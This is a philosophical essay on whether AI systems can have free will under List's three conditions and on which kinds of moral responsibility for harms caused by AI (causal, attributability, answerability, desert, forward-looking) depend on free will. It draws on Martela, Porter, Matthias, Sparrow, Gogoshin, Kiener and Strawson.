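This verdict is less secure than the one about the thermostat. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write out the program's rule as a table, and people who play against strong programs predict their moves by asking what would help the program win, which is why a chess computer was one of Dennett's favourite examples. If a program fails List's test whenever a goal-free description of it exists in principle, then every program fails, because every program has such a description. If it fails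 only when someone could use that description in practice, a strong chess program may pass. List seems to mean the second, since he says an AI system could qualify if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible". He may then have to accept that some chess programs have a very narrow sort of free will, and he does allow that free will comes in degrees.

For a harder case, suppose a hospital uses an agent to keep its pharmacy stocked. The agent consists of a language model, a memory and software for reading emails and placing orders. When it receives notice that the usual supplier can't deliver a sedative before Monday, it checks how much is left and buys from a more expensive supplier.

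The first condition requires the agent to have something like beliefs. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they only produce text that statistically fits the text they receive. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that a system might come to have beliefs because they help it produce the right text, as an accurate map helps someone find her way to Toronto. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the internal states of some language models encode where places are and when events happened. This modest evidence suggests that models represent some facts about the world, but not that the pharmacy agent has stable beliefs about sedatives.

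The second condition is easy to meet if List is right about intentional explanations. The natural explanation of the order is that the agent had two suppliers to choose from and took the one that could deliver in time. On his view, the agent can meet the condition even if the underlying arithmetic is deterministic.

The third condition is the most useful because the hospital can test it. Its engineers could change the first supplier's email to promise delivery on Friday, and see whether the agent now buys the cheaper drug. They could then keep the Monday date but reword the email, and see whether the agent still pays more. If it passes both tests, its order seems to depend on how it represents the delivery date. If it buys from whichever supplier comes second on the list, its apparent belief about delivery makes no difference, and it lacks causal control over the order, however sensible its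 explanation sounds.

An agent that did well on many such tests could reasonably be said to have free will in List's sense, at least when it orders drugs. List's aim is to provide the criteria, so he does not say that any existing system meets them.

### Predictable, prompted and unconscious systems

List rejects some writers' view that a machine would have to be unpredictable to have free will. He points out that his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know what he likes, but the choice is still his. The pharmacy agent would be no freer if it sometimes bought bandages for no reason.

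Sven Nyholm makes a better objection, that machines don't act on their own. People start, supervise and manage them, so he thinks we should regard what they do as a collaboration in which humans are in charge. List replies that a system may exercise free will only while it is active, like a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant for the winter. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and deals with threats that nobody described to it in advance. This answers the point that machines act only when prompted, since a person who is asked to do something can still choose how to do it. But Nyholm's point about supervision concerns who should answer for the result. List's conditions don't settle that, because a supervised trainee has free will too.

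List also separates free will from consciousness. A philosophical "zombie", a being that behaves exactly as we do but experiences nothing, could meet all three conditions for free will, if such a being is conceivable. A creature could also, in principle, have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. Free will and consciousness may always occur together in the animals we know, but List thinks it better to define them separately and then investigate whether they do. His argument assumes that something without experiences could have real beliefs and desires, which some philosophers deny.

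List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choice rather than to its hardware, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain. So the pharmacy agent could have free will without the hospital's computer having it. He thinks companies can have free will for similar reasons, since economists routinely explain what firms do by treating them as agents that choose between options.

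He thinks that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes plausibly have free will on his definition, but we don't hold a chimpanzee morally responsible for theft. To be responsible, an agent also needs the capacity for moral thought. So even if the pharmacy agent had free will, it might not be to blame if the hospital ran out of sedatives.

### Voyager and Spitenik

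Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further than List and claims that some AI agents already have free will. His 2025 paper applies List's three conditions to two agents, according to the abstract included in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*

One agent is Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft. It sends descriptions of its situation to a language model, GPT-4, which suggests a suitable next task and writes programs to carry it out. If Voyager is carrying stone, sticks and a wooden pickaxe, for example, it might decide to make a stone pickaxe. It stores the programs that work and reuses them for harder tasks. The other agent is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone.

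Martela asks whether understanding and predicting these agents' behaviour requires us to assume that they have free will. He concludes that the only viable explanation of their behaviour is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional* free will. He does not claim that they are conscious or have *physical* free will, which would mean that their intentions alter physical chains of causes.

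Spitenik adds little to the case, because a fictional drone has whatever abilities its author gives it. Voyager is better evidence, but "only viable" seems too strong. An engineer can explain much of what Voyager does from its design: the developers told the language model to aim to discover as many diverse things as possible, so it keeps suggesting tasks that the agent hasn't done yet. This explanation mentions neither microchips nor what Voyager wants. It is less good at explaining why Voyager made a pickaxe and not a fishing rod, and there it helps to say that Voyager was trying to get better tools. So there are probably good explanatory reasons to treat Voyager as an agent, which would satisfy List's later test but not obviously Martela's.

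List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he would drop the distinction between functional and physical free will because it could suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. List thinks free will only ever exists at the level of agents. They also use the test differently. List takes explanatory success as evidence of a real capacity. Martela says in an interview, ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, that if we must assume something makes free choices in order to understand it, then it has free will. Martela's view is closer to Dennett's.

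The press text about Martela's paper says that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique by two philosophers in Tehran, warns about this shift. It argues that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, and that calling this free will will let companies claim that the system, not the company, made the decision. It holds that real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, an ability that depends on consciousness and emotions such as guilt.

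The worry about companies is reasonable but doesn't justify rejecting the definition. List says explicitly that free will is not enough for responsibility, and a machine's responsibility would not cancel anyone else's. Martela says in the interview that if a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and train it, but the owner is still responsible. He thinks developers carry the main responsibility for what a drone does. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as saying that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct a machine how to behave. The requirement that an agent revise its ultimate goals is also very demanding, since many people never do so and may still have free will.

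### Responding to reasons

List insists on alternatives, but Frankfurt's story of Jones and the mayor persuaded many compatibilists to look for an account of control that doesn't need them. The best-known is Fischer and Mark Ravizza's reasons-responsiveness, on which a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons. A person acting through that process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. The person must also be able to act on them, so that in at least one situation a good reason to do something else would lead the person to do it. A compulsive hand-washer may fail this second requirement, because he would keep washing even if the building were on fire.

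Fischer and Ravizza examine only the process that led to the action, in order to exclude people like Black. Jones shot because of his own deliberation, which might have led him to put the gun away if he had seen the mayor's children in the room. He is therefore responsive to reasons, although he had no alternative.

Responsiveness to reasons is probably the easiest compatibilist condition to test on a machine. A program that decides which patients need a doctor, for instance, should respond if a man with chest pains turns out to have had a heart attack last year, but not if the only change is that his name is typed in capital letters. A system that changes its answer whenever anything changes is sensitive to its input, but that doesn't make it sensitive to reasons.

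*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) was an early attempt to test language models for something like this. Porter gave four models a dilemma in which a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. He set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero so that their answers would be deterministic. The models had to score each outcome from −100 to +100 and choose one. Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, and added pedestrians until it was willing to sacrifice her. Next, friends pleaded with the model and judged its decision. Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions for inconsistencies and to describe any "cognitive dissonance" they had experienced.

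All four models sacrificed a stranger to save two pedestrians, and all four refused to sacrifice their mother for two. They then differed a great deal:

| Model | Pedestrians needed before it sacrificed its mother | Pedestrians needed when friends pleaded | Later disagreed with some decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes |
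| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No |

Porter concludes that the models deliberate rationally, respond to reasons and show the main features of compatibilist free will. The experiment doesn't support this. Porter says the hypothesis would be false if the models' decisions never changed, but a program that picked numbers according to the length of the question would also change its decisions. The experiment never changed only an irrelevant detail, so the results can't distinguish responding to reasons from responding to wording. The pleading friends come closest to such a test, and one model changed its answer from 20 pedestrians to 500. The models did badly on it by their own later account, since Porter reports that they recognised social pressure as an undue influence.

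The data also have problems. The two options swap meanings between the description of the method and the description of the results, and several scores, such as −175, fall outside the scale. The models have no mothers, so they may have been writing what a person in the story would say. If a language model describes discomfort because someone asked it to, the description is weak evidence that it feels any. Porter acknowledges that the study used few scenarios and few models, and that the models may only be imitating human values.

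A better experiment could fix most of this by using many dilemmas, repeating each one in different words, and mixing good reasons with bad ones. If a model did well, we would learn that it responds to reasons, which would be worth knowing before a hospital let it make decisions. But Professor Plum responds to reasons in all four of Pereboom's cases, and Pereboom still denies that he deserves blame for the murder. No result of this kind could change a sceptic's mind about desert, because the sceptic's doubts don't depend on whether an agent responds to reasons.

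### Whether this changes the subject

A responsibility sceptic can therefore accept nearly everything List says about machines and reply that he has answered a different question. The dispute was about whether people have the control they would need to deserve blame simply for what they did. List defines a kind of control that helps us explain behaviour. People have it, and perhaps some machines do, but whether it is enough for anyone to deserve blame is still in dispute.

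List's account supports this reply. He says that free will as he defines it is primarily descriptive and explanatory, whereas moral responsibility is normative. But he also describes sceptics, including Pereboom, as thinking that our choices are no more under our control than reflexes. Pereboom in fact rejects only basic desert, so evidence that people have List's three capacities is not evidence against him.

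List could reply that the sceptics were the first to change the meaning of "free will". A judge who asks whether someone signed a contract of her own free will wants to know whether anyone threatened or drugged her, not whether the distant past determined her choice. This fairly describes how courts use the phrase. But a judge who sends someone to prison because he deserves it is assuming more than the absence of threats or drugs, and a sceptic can reasonably ask what justifies that assumption. Experiments can help show what ordinary people mean by free will, but not whether anyone is right to rely on that notion.

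Whether List's definition answers the argument from disagreement depends on what we use it for. The argument was that we can't use a criterion to sort machines from humans if philosophers don't agree that humans meet it. Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics can all agree that a normal adult pursues goals, that we explain what she does by citing options she could have taken, and that her intentions make a difference to what she does. If "free will" only names these three things, the three groups have no reason to disagree about whether humans have it, and they could all apply the criterion to the pharmacy agent. They might still argue about which explanation of the agent is better, but they could make some progress by checking which one predicts its behaviour.

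If the definition is meant to specify the kind of freedom that moral responsibility requires, it commits List to one side of the free will debate. It makes physical determinism irrelevant, which incompatibilists dispute, and List cites the compatibilist majority among philosophers in support. Citing a majority doesn't answer someone who objects to relying on disputed theories. List could be right, but he would have to win the old debate with incompatibilists to show it.

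The hospital could get all the practical benefits of the definition by calling its agent a "choice-making system". From that label, the engineers would know to study the agent's goals and representations when something goes wrong, and to try giving it better information before they rewrite its code. The phrase "free will" also suggests that the agent has met one of the requirements for deserving blame. The engineers don't need that suggestion to keep the pharmacy stocked, and a sceptic or a libertarian would dispute it.

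## Which kinds of moral responsibility depend on free will

Suppose the hospital does run out of sedatives, but because of a man, not a machine. Omar, a pharmacist, read the supplier's warning that the next delivery would be late. He ignored it because he wanted to go home on time, and a woman had to wait two days in pain for an operation. Everyone at the hospital agrees that Omar is responsible, but they could mean at least five things:

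1. Causal responsibility: what Omar did, or failed to do, led to the shortage.
2. Attributability: what he did reflects the sort of person he is, someone who cares more about his evening than about the patients.
3. Answerability: other people can properly ask him why he did it, and expect him to justify himself.
4. Accountability in the basic desert sense: he deserves resentment or punishment just for having knowingly ignored the warning.
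5. Forward-looking responsibility: his colleagues have good reason to hold him responsible because of what this will achieve, such as making him more careful.

Authors use these words differently. Accountability in Floridi's sense, for example, is closer to causal responsibility than to desert.

Responsibility sceptics deny that Omar deserves to suffer, because his laziness comes from his genes, upbringing or luck. But the laziness is still his, and it still caused the shortage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attributability makes no appeal to desert, so a sceptic can accept it. For example, the murder Professor Plum commits shows how selfish he is, even if neuroscientists made him that way.

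Answerability can survive too. T. M. Scanlon and Hilary Bok hold that someone is answerable for an action if it is connected to her capacity to weigh reasons in a way that opens her to demands to justify it. Pereboom accepts this kind of responsibility. If Omar has no good answer, his colleagues can ask him to think about what this shows about him, to apologise and to change. Pereboom justifies such conversations as ways to protect people from further harm, reconcile the wrongdoer with those he has wronged, and improve his character. So Pereboom treats answerability as forward-looking, though someone else might think Omar owes the patient an answer whether or not it does any good.

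Forward-looking responsibility still requires some control. If Omar missed the email because he was having a seizure, criticising him won't make him more careful. But he only needs to be able to understand criticism and act on it, and Pereboom and Caruso never deny that people can do this.

### Matthias's learning lift

When people worry that nobody will be responsible for the harm machines do, it is often unclear which of these senses they have in mind. The worry got its name from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument goes roughly like this:

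1. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. If a machine changes its own rules while people are using it, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control exactly what it will do.
3. So we cannot justly hold either of them responsible for what it does.
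4. Nobody else has more control over the machine, and society is unlikely to give such machines up.
5. So there will be more and more harms for which no one is responsible.

Matthias thinks responsibility for learning machines differs from responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. But suppose a lift learns from the traffic in an office building, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The maker can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars.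 He fears that learning machines will make such accidents much more common.

Premise 2 supports premise 3 less well than it seems to. Matthias says that machines which learn by trial and error are bound to make errors. If so, the lift's maker can foresee that it will sometimes strand people, even if she can't foresee when. Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that an officer who has no control over a particular harm from a weapon may still control the risk of it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

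In another footnote, Matthias says that the debate about determinism makes no difference to the practical problems he discusses. He is right that the maker's ignorance would excuse her on any plausible theory. But "gap" suggests that some responsibility we would normally find is missing, and whether it is depends on the kind of responsibility. Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or who is rightly subject to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The maker can explain why she designed the lift as she did, so there is no obvious gap in answerability. If resentment has to be deserved, a sceptic about free will would say that it would have been out of place even if a man had stranded the executive on purpose, so she would not think that the learning lift creates a gap.

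Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to assign responsibility to whoever starts the machine. He imagines a car factory where robots detect a missing part and improvise a replacement, so the finished car differs from the design. He denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program someone had started. But being one of the causes of a result, as the person who pressed the button is, doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold her entirely responsible for a result she could neither foresee nor control.

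The Irish Times (2023) later reported Matthias as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This problem differs from the one with the lift, because a powerful company may escape responsibility even when everyone knows what it did.

### Sparrow's robots and Danaher's retribution gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity that we would normally call a war crime. His argument has three steps:

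1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. No one can justly be held responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. So it would be unethical to use such weapons in war.

He supports the second step by considering three candidates for responsibility, and Oimann and Tollon summarise his reasons in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. The programmers could neither predict nor control what the weapon would do after it had learned from experience. The officer who sent it did not choose its targets. The weapon itself would need to have inner states about as complex as a person's and express them in a way that made moral demands on us.

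Sparrow wants to rule out these robots without ruling out war, so he needs a sense of "responsible" in which human soldiers can be responsible and the robots can't. Basic desert gives him that only if the sceptics about free will are wrong. If they are right, nobody deserves blame for any death, and his requirement that someone be responsible for deaths in war would also condemn wars between armies with rifles. He could use answerability instead, since a soldier who shoots a prisoner can explain himself to a court and a robot cannot. But an officer who sent the robot knowing the risk can also answer for sending it. Sparrow could fairly object that sending a dangerous weapon is not the same as deciding to kill the prisoner. He would then have to explain why a just war requires someone to answer for that particular decision.

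The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this type of worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, a description that suits John Danaher's version particularly well. Danaher cites psychological evidence that people are "innate retributivists", who want someone to suffer for a serious wrong. If a robot causes the harm and no one is a fitting target for this desire, he calls the result a retribution gap. He thinks people rely on the law to deal with their desire for retribution, and worries that they will lose trust in the law if it can't.

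The missing target for retribution is someone with basic desert. But Danaher's worry about trust in the law requires only that people want retribution and are angry when they don't get it. A sceptic can readily believe this while also thinking that nobody is ever a fitting target, though people don't notice this when a murderer is on trial. Steven Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher that our retributive intuitions can't justify retributive blame. He may be right, but unjustified anger can still damage trust in the courts. Peter Königs replies, more relevantly, that purely forward-looking sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice. If he is right, the law could manage the problem without anyone deserving to suffer.

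### Whether the gap matters

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, complains that this debate ignores centuries of scepticism about responsibility. Most of its participants assume that moral responsibility is vital to a decent society and ask only whether machines threaten it. She agrees that machines can't be morally responsible and that responsibility gaps therefore exist, but denies that the gaps are new or make things much worse.

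Gogoshin shares the sceptics' doubts about blame without relying on their arguments about free will. She argues that blaming people may not achieve what we care about, even if they do have basic desert. She thinks the main aims of our practices of blame and praise are to encourage responsible behaviour and repair harm, and that these practices often do both badly.

She cites work by Hanna Pickard and others suggesting that blame makes it harder for people who misuse drugs to change their behaviour. Blame can also teach people to avoid blame rather than harm, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid fines. It can enforce bad rules as effectively as good ones. Poor and badly educated wrongdoers often find it harder to make amends, and others then blame them again for failing to.

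Her main example of an alternative comes from Waller. He says Toyota used to punish and fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small problems until they became big ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Then Toyota began to treat reports of problems as useful and to look for causes in the whole system, and its cars became famous for their quality. Waller tells a similar story about air traffic control, where errors fell dramatically.

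These examples are suggestive, but Toyota started listening to its workers and looking for deeper causes at the same time as it stopped blaming them, so we can't tell how much the lack of blame contributed. A factory that forgives a worker for forgetting a bolt could still blame one who loosens bolts on purpose. None of this evidence concerns the people who build or sell AI, who may respond to blame quite differently from drug users or factory workers.

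Gogoshin then asks what we would lose by using machines. We already protect ourselves from children and animals without holding them morally responsible, and engineers can often correct a machine more easily than anyone can reform a person. We might miss the satisfaction of making a wrongdoer answer for what he did, but human wrongdoers often deny us this too. She suspects that some of our unease about AI is about moral autonomy rather than responsibility. People tend to trust those who make moral decisions out of guilt and empathy, which a machine can at best imitate. She adds that many responsible people don't exercise much moral autonomy either.

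### Taking charge before release

Gogoshin proposes replacing blame with control over a system before it is in use. Everyone with a legitimate stake in the system should fully endorse its release, knowing what it does, how often it goes wrong and how badly. Their consent should depend on how necessary the system is and whether it serves the public interest. If they agree, they share responsibility for what happens and treat mistakes as chances to improve the system.

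They share what Waller calls take-charge responsibility. A woman who agrees to organise a conference takes charge of inviting the speakers and booking the rooms. If a snowstorm keeps the speakers away, she doesn't deserve blame. Waller thinks she wouldn't deserve it even if the conference failed because she was lazy, but in both cases it was her job to make the conference work. Taking charge in this sense doesn't require the disputed kind of free will.

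The proposal is attractive but demanding. Every pedestrian has a stake in a city's driverless taxis, and a single person who refused to endorse them could apparently keep them off the road. Gogoshin acknowledges that she hasn't worked out who counts as a legitimate stakeholder.

A more serious difficulty is that the company might lie about how often its taxis crash, which would make the stakeholders' consent worth very little. Gogoshin hopes that her conditions will protect us from negligent and malicious companies, yet she rejects even forward-looking blame. Toyota's workers hid defects because they feared punishment, so they had little reason to continue once Toyota stopped punishing them. But a taxi company would have a reason to hide crashes even if nobody ever blamed it, because crashes are bad for business. The city could take away the company's licence without mentioning blame, but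 if it did so to make this company and others more honest, it would be holding the company responsible in the forward-looking sense.

Gogoshin could accept that and still reject resentment and punishment for their own sake. This more modest position is easier to defend. It also narrows her disagreement with the gap theorists, since both sides could agree that someone must face consequences and disagree only about whether anyone has to deserve them.

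### Answering for harm that is nobody's fault

A city that wants to learn from a crash needs people to explain what they did. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people have a duty to give such explanations, even if none of them did anything wrong. He holds that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He calls this *strict* moral answerability because it doesn't require fault.

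Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened, that he took care and that he acknowledges his part in it. This is controversial. David Shoemaker, for example, says the driver is not answerable, because the death doesn't reflect anything about his judgement.

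Kiener defends his view with John Gardner's idea that reasons do not disappear when we fail to do what they require. If a father can't take his children to the beach today, he should take them tomorrow or, failing that, make it up to them or apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer keep this child safe, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. If he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them further.

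AI puts more people in the driver's position. Suppose Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, buys tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either better software or better tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener says that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and so, probably, are many of the testers, regulators and designers. The result is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because we can't make everyone answer, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

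Picking people out may be less arbitrary than Kiener suggests. He grants that someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach her first. We could also start with whoever is most able to prevent the next crash. Kiener considers a case in which Dan's settings make the car speed up, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so otherwise. He says only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's system didn't cause it. An investigator should still want to talk to Carol, because forward-looking responsibility includes anyone whose software may cause the next crash.

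A sceptic can accept strict answerability, because if it applies to a driver who did nothing wrong, it can't depend on his deserving blame. Kiener supports strict answerability partly by saying that we could blame a driver who shrugged off the child's death. But a sceptic could say instead that shrugging it off would hurt the parents, which is reason enough not to do it.

Kiener doubts that we would need blame if we had a fair system for making people answer, but he adds that blame may still be warranted, and even valuable, when an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. He doesn't discuss Gogoshin, but he could reply to her that we should ask for answers first and blame people only if the answers reveal something blameworthy. She could respond that engineers who expect blame afterwards will be tempted to lie, as Toyota's workers were. Both are probably right about some cases, and who is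 right about a given company depends more on its incentives than on free will.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the gap debate has made little progress because its participants disagree, without saying so, about an older question, which is whether our practices of holding people responsible depend on who is responsible or determine it. Before P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, philosophers usually thought that whether we should hold someone responsible depends on whether she *is* responsible, which depends on what she is capable of. Oimann and Tollon call such theories response-independent. Many philosophers take Strawson to have reversed this order with a response-dependent theory, on which our practices of resenting, forgiving and thanking each other determine who is responsible.

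Oimann and Tollon read seven authors with this in mind:

| Author | Kind of theory | Does AI create a responsibility gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, Roff | Response-independent | Yes |
| Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich | Response-independent | No |
| Tigard, Coeckelbergh | Response-dependent | No |

They found no one who combines a responsibility gap with a response-dependent theory. This makes sense, because if nobody is responsible unless our practices make them so, we can respond to new machines by adjusting the practices. Their sample is small, and they sorted authors partly by whether they used words like "control" and "autonomy", so the pattern may have exceptions in the wider literature. Danaher is hard to classify because his retribution gap is about what people feel, but he says that legitimate blame depends on the agent's capacities.

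Daniel Tigard goes furthest in the other direction. According to Gogoshin, he argues that machines can be responsible in ways that fit our existing practices, which are already varied and flexible. Tigard points out that we deal with an immense range of individuals, and that holding someone answerable is different from holding her accountable, so there is no single gap to close. If a driverless car failed to brake, for example, investigators could read its records to find out why, check whether it would make the same mistake again, and retrain it. These responses resemble asking a person to explain herself, judging her character and trying to reform her, but they are much less substantial. The records may explain what caused the car to keep going, but Kiener expects an answerable person to say what good she saw in what she did, and the car may not have seen any good in what it did.

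Response-dependent theories also risk making responsibility depend on popular opinion. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started to blame them. Defenders usually reply that blame has to be fitting as well as common. They need this reply for machines too, because psychologists have found that people are often willing to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon say that this evidence is most awkward for authors like Tigard, who would have to either explain why such blame is unfitting or accept it.

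A sceptic can reasonably ask whether people have free will if responsibility depends on their capacities, but showing that they lack some special kind of control wouldn't refute a theory on which our practices determine who is responsible. Sparrow excuses the programmers because they lack control, and denies that the robot is responsible because it lacks the right inner states. Since he judges both by their capacities, he can't ignore a sceptic who says that soldiers also lack a necessary capacity. This supports Gogoshin's complaint, at least against those who believe in the responsibility gap.

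### A driverless car kills a pedestrian

A driverless car hits and kills a woman who is crossing the road with a large mirror. The software did not recognise her as a person. In tests, the engineers had found that it sometimes failed to notice people carrying large objects. They understood the danger but approved the software because they were tired of delays. The company's directors read the test results and put the car on the road to beat a competitor. The car can learn from its mistakes, but it has no values of its own and no idea that killing people is wrong.

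The table gives the verdicts of a libertarian, a compatibilist who believes in basic desert (not all do), and a responsibility sceptic:

| Sense of "responsible" | Who | Libertarian | Compatibilist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attributability | Car | No | No | No |
| Attributability | Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
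| Attributability | Company | Yes, if it has values of its own | Yes, if it has values of its own | Yes, if it has values of its own |
| Answerability | Car | No | No | No |
| Answerability | Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answerability | Company | Yes, through its directors | Yes, through its directors | Yes, through its directors |
| Basic desert | Car | No | No | No |
| Basic desert | Engineers | Yes, if their decision was open in the right way | Yes | No |
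| Basic desert | Company | Yes, if its directors' decision was open in the right way | Yes, if it can respond to moral reasons | No |
| Forward-looking | Car | No, though engineers can retrain it | No, though engineers can retrain it | No, though engineers can retrain it |
| Forward-looking | Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward-looking | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the fifteen rows change with the theory of free will, the ones on whether the engineers and the company deserve blame. All three philosophers can agree that the engineers' approval helped to cause the death, that it showed how little they cared about safety, that they owe the woman's family an explanation, and that holding them responsible may save lives.

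A libertarian and a sceptic may still disagree about what to do next. The libertarian might think that a sanction is fair only if the engineers deserve it, however much good it would do. The sceptic will object to any sanction harsher than is needed to do that good. The company's rows also involve a dispute among philosophers that has little to do with free will, about whether a company itself has values and responds to reasons or only its members do.

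The verdicts on the car are the same in every column because the car in the example is so simple. If it understood what it was doing as well as Ruth does, all three philosophers might call it answerable, but they would disagree about whether it deserved blame, as they do about the program in her example. Tigard might object to some of the verdicts even about the simple car.

Suppose instead that the engineers tested the software thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen that it would miss a woman with a mirror. This is the sort of case that worries Matthias. Because nobody could have known, the libertarian and the compatibilist now agree with the sceptic that neither the engineers nor the company deserve blame. If Kiener is right, the engineers and the company still have to answer to the family. The three philosophers disagree only about whether the family is missing something. The libertarian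 and the compatibilist think it lacks what the families of most murder victims have, a person who deserves blame for the death, but the sceptic thinks those families don't have one either.

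## Whether responsibility practices can do without an answer

The woman who waited two days in pain because Omar ignored the supplier's warning will probably resent him. She may also be grateful to the nurse who sat with her. She is unlikely to ask whether determinism is true before she feels either, and Strawson argues in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that she doesn't need to.

If he is right, we can go on holding people responsible without knowing whether anyone has free will. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that blame is useful. But these arguments are about people, and our need to blame one another does not show that we need to blame a program.

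### Resentment and goodwill

Strawson begins with a dispute between two groups he calls optimists and pessimists. Optimists think that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, because they get people to behave in ways that are good for society. Pessimists reply that this is the wrong kind of justification, because punishment is just only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and he could deserve it only if determinism were false. Strawson, who claimed not to know exactly what determinism is, agrees with the pessimists that the optimists have left something out, but disagrees with them about what it is.

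Strawson thinks the optimists have forgotten how people feel about each other. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way that she won't resent the accident. People care a great deal whether others treat them with goodwill, malice or indifference. Strawson calls their responses "reactive attitudes", which include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Someone who asks for forgiveness is partly admitting that others could properly resent their attitude and partly giving that attitude up.

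The patient's brother may be indignant on her behalf about what Omar did, and Omar may feel guilty. According to Strawson, resentment, indignation and guilt all rest on the demand that people show each other a reasonable amount of goodwill. A man who resented every slight to himself but never minded what happened to anyone else would be very strange.

### Excuses and exemptions

Some facts, such as that the agent didn't know or that somebody pushed him, show that a particular injury is not a reason for resentment. Philosophers now usually call these excuses. If the supplier's email had never reached Omar, the patient would have no reason to resent him for the shortage, though she could still resent him if he were rude to her the next day. Strawson says that an excuse doesn't change our view of the person as a responsible agent, because it shows that he may have had all the goodwill we demand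 of him.

Other considerations, which philosophers call exemptions, change how we see the person. He may be a small child or have severe delusions. We then tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We may still fear, pity or even love him, but we do not resent him. Strawson says we can talk to such a person, and even negotiate with him, but can at most pretend to reason with him. He contrasts the objective attitude with the participant attitude, which we take in ordinary relationships.

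We can also take the objective attitude toward normal adults for a while. Omar's manager might get tired of arguing with him and start to wonder what reminder would make him read his email. Strawson thinks we cannot keep this up for long.

His list of exemptions includes people who were particularly unfortunate in their upbringing, which makes it harder to say where exemptions end. Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), an article about a book by Dennett and Caruso, describes a hypothetical accountant who embezzles hundreds of thousands of dollars. He asks for leniency because he grew up in poverty, but he turns out to have embezzled before. Few people would conclude that they couldn't have an ordinary relationship with him. But a sceptic will ask why a terrible childhood exempts someone and a fairly bad one doesn't, since nobody chooses either.

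### Why determinism is supposed to make no difference

Strawson asks whether accepting determinism would, or should, lead us to give up the reactive attitudes altogether. His argument that it wouldn't and shouldn't goes roughly like this:

1. We stop resenting people when they have an excuse, or when we see them as unfit for ordinary adult relationships.
2. Determinism does not imply that everyone always has an excuse. Even if it is true, people often know what they are doing and sometimes mean harm.
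3. Determinism does not imply that everyone is unfit for ordinary relationships, because abnormality cannot be the universal condition.
4. So determinism could undermine the reactive attitudes only by leading us to take the objective attitude toward everyone, all the time.
5. We are not capable of doing that. And when we do take the objective attitude toward someone, we never do so because we think that determinism is true of what he does.

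Children provide some of the best evidence for the last point. As a girl grows up, her parents gradually begin to reason with her and hold her responsible. This cannot be because her behaviour is becoming less determined, since determinism, if true, applies to her equally at three and at thirty.

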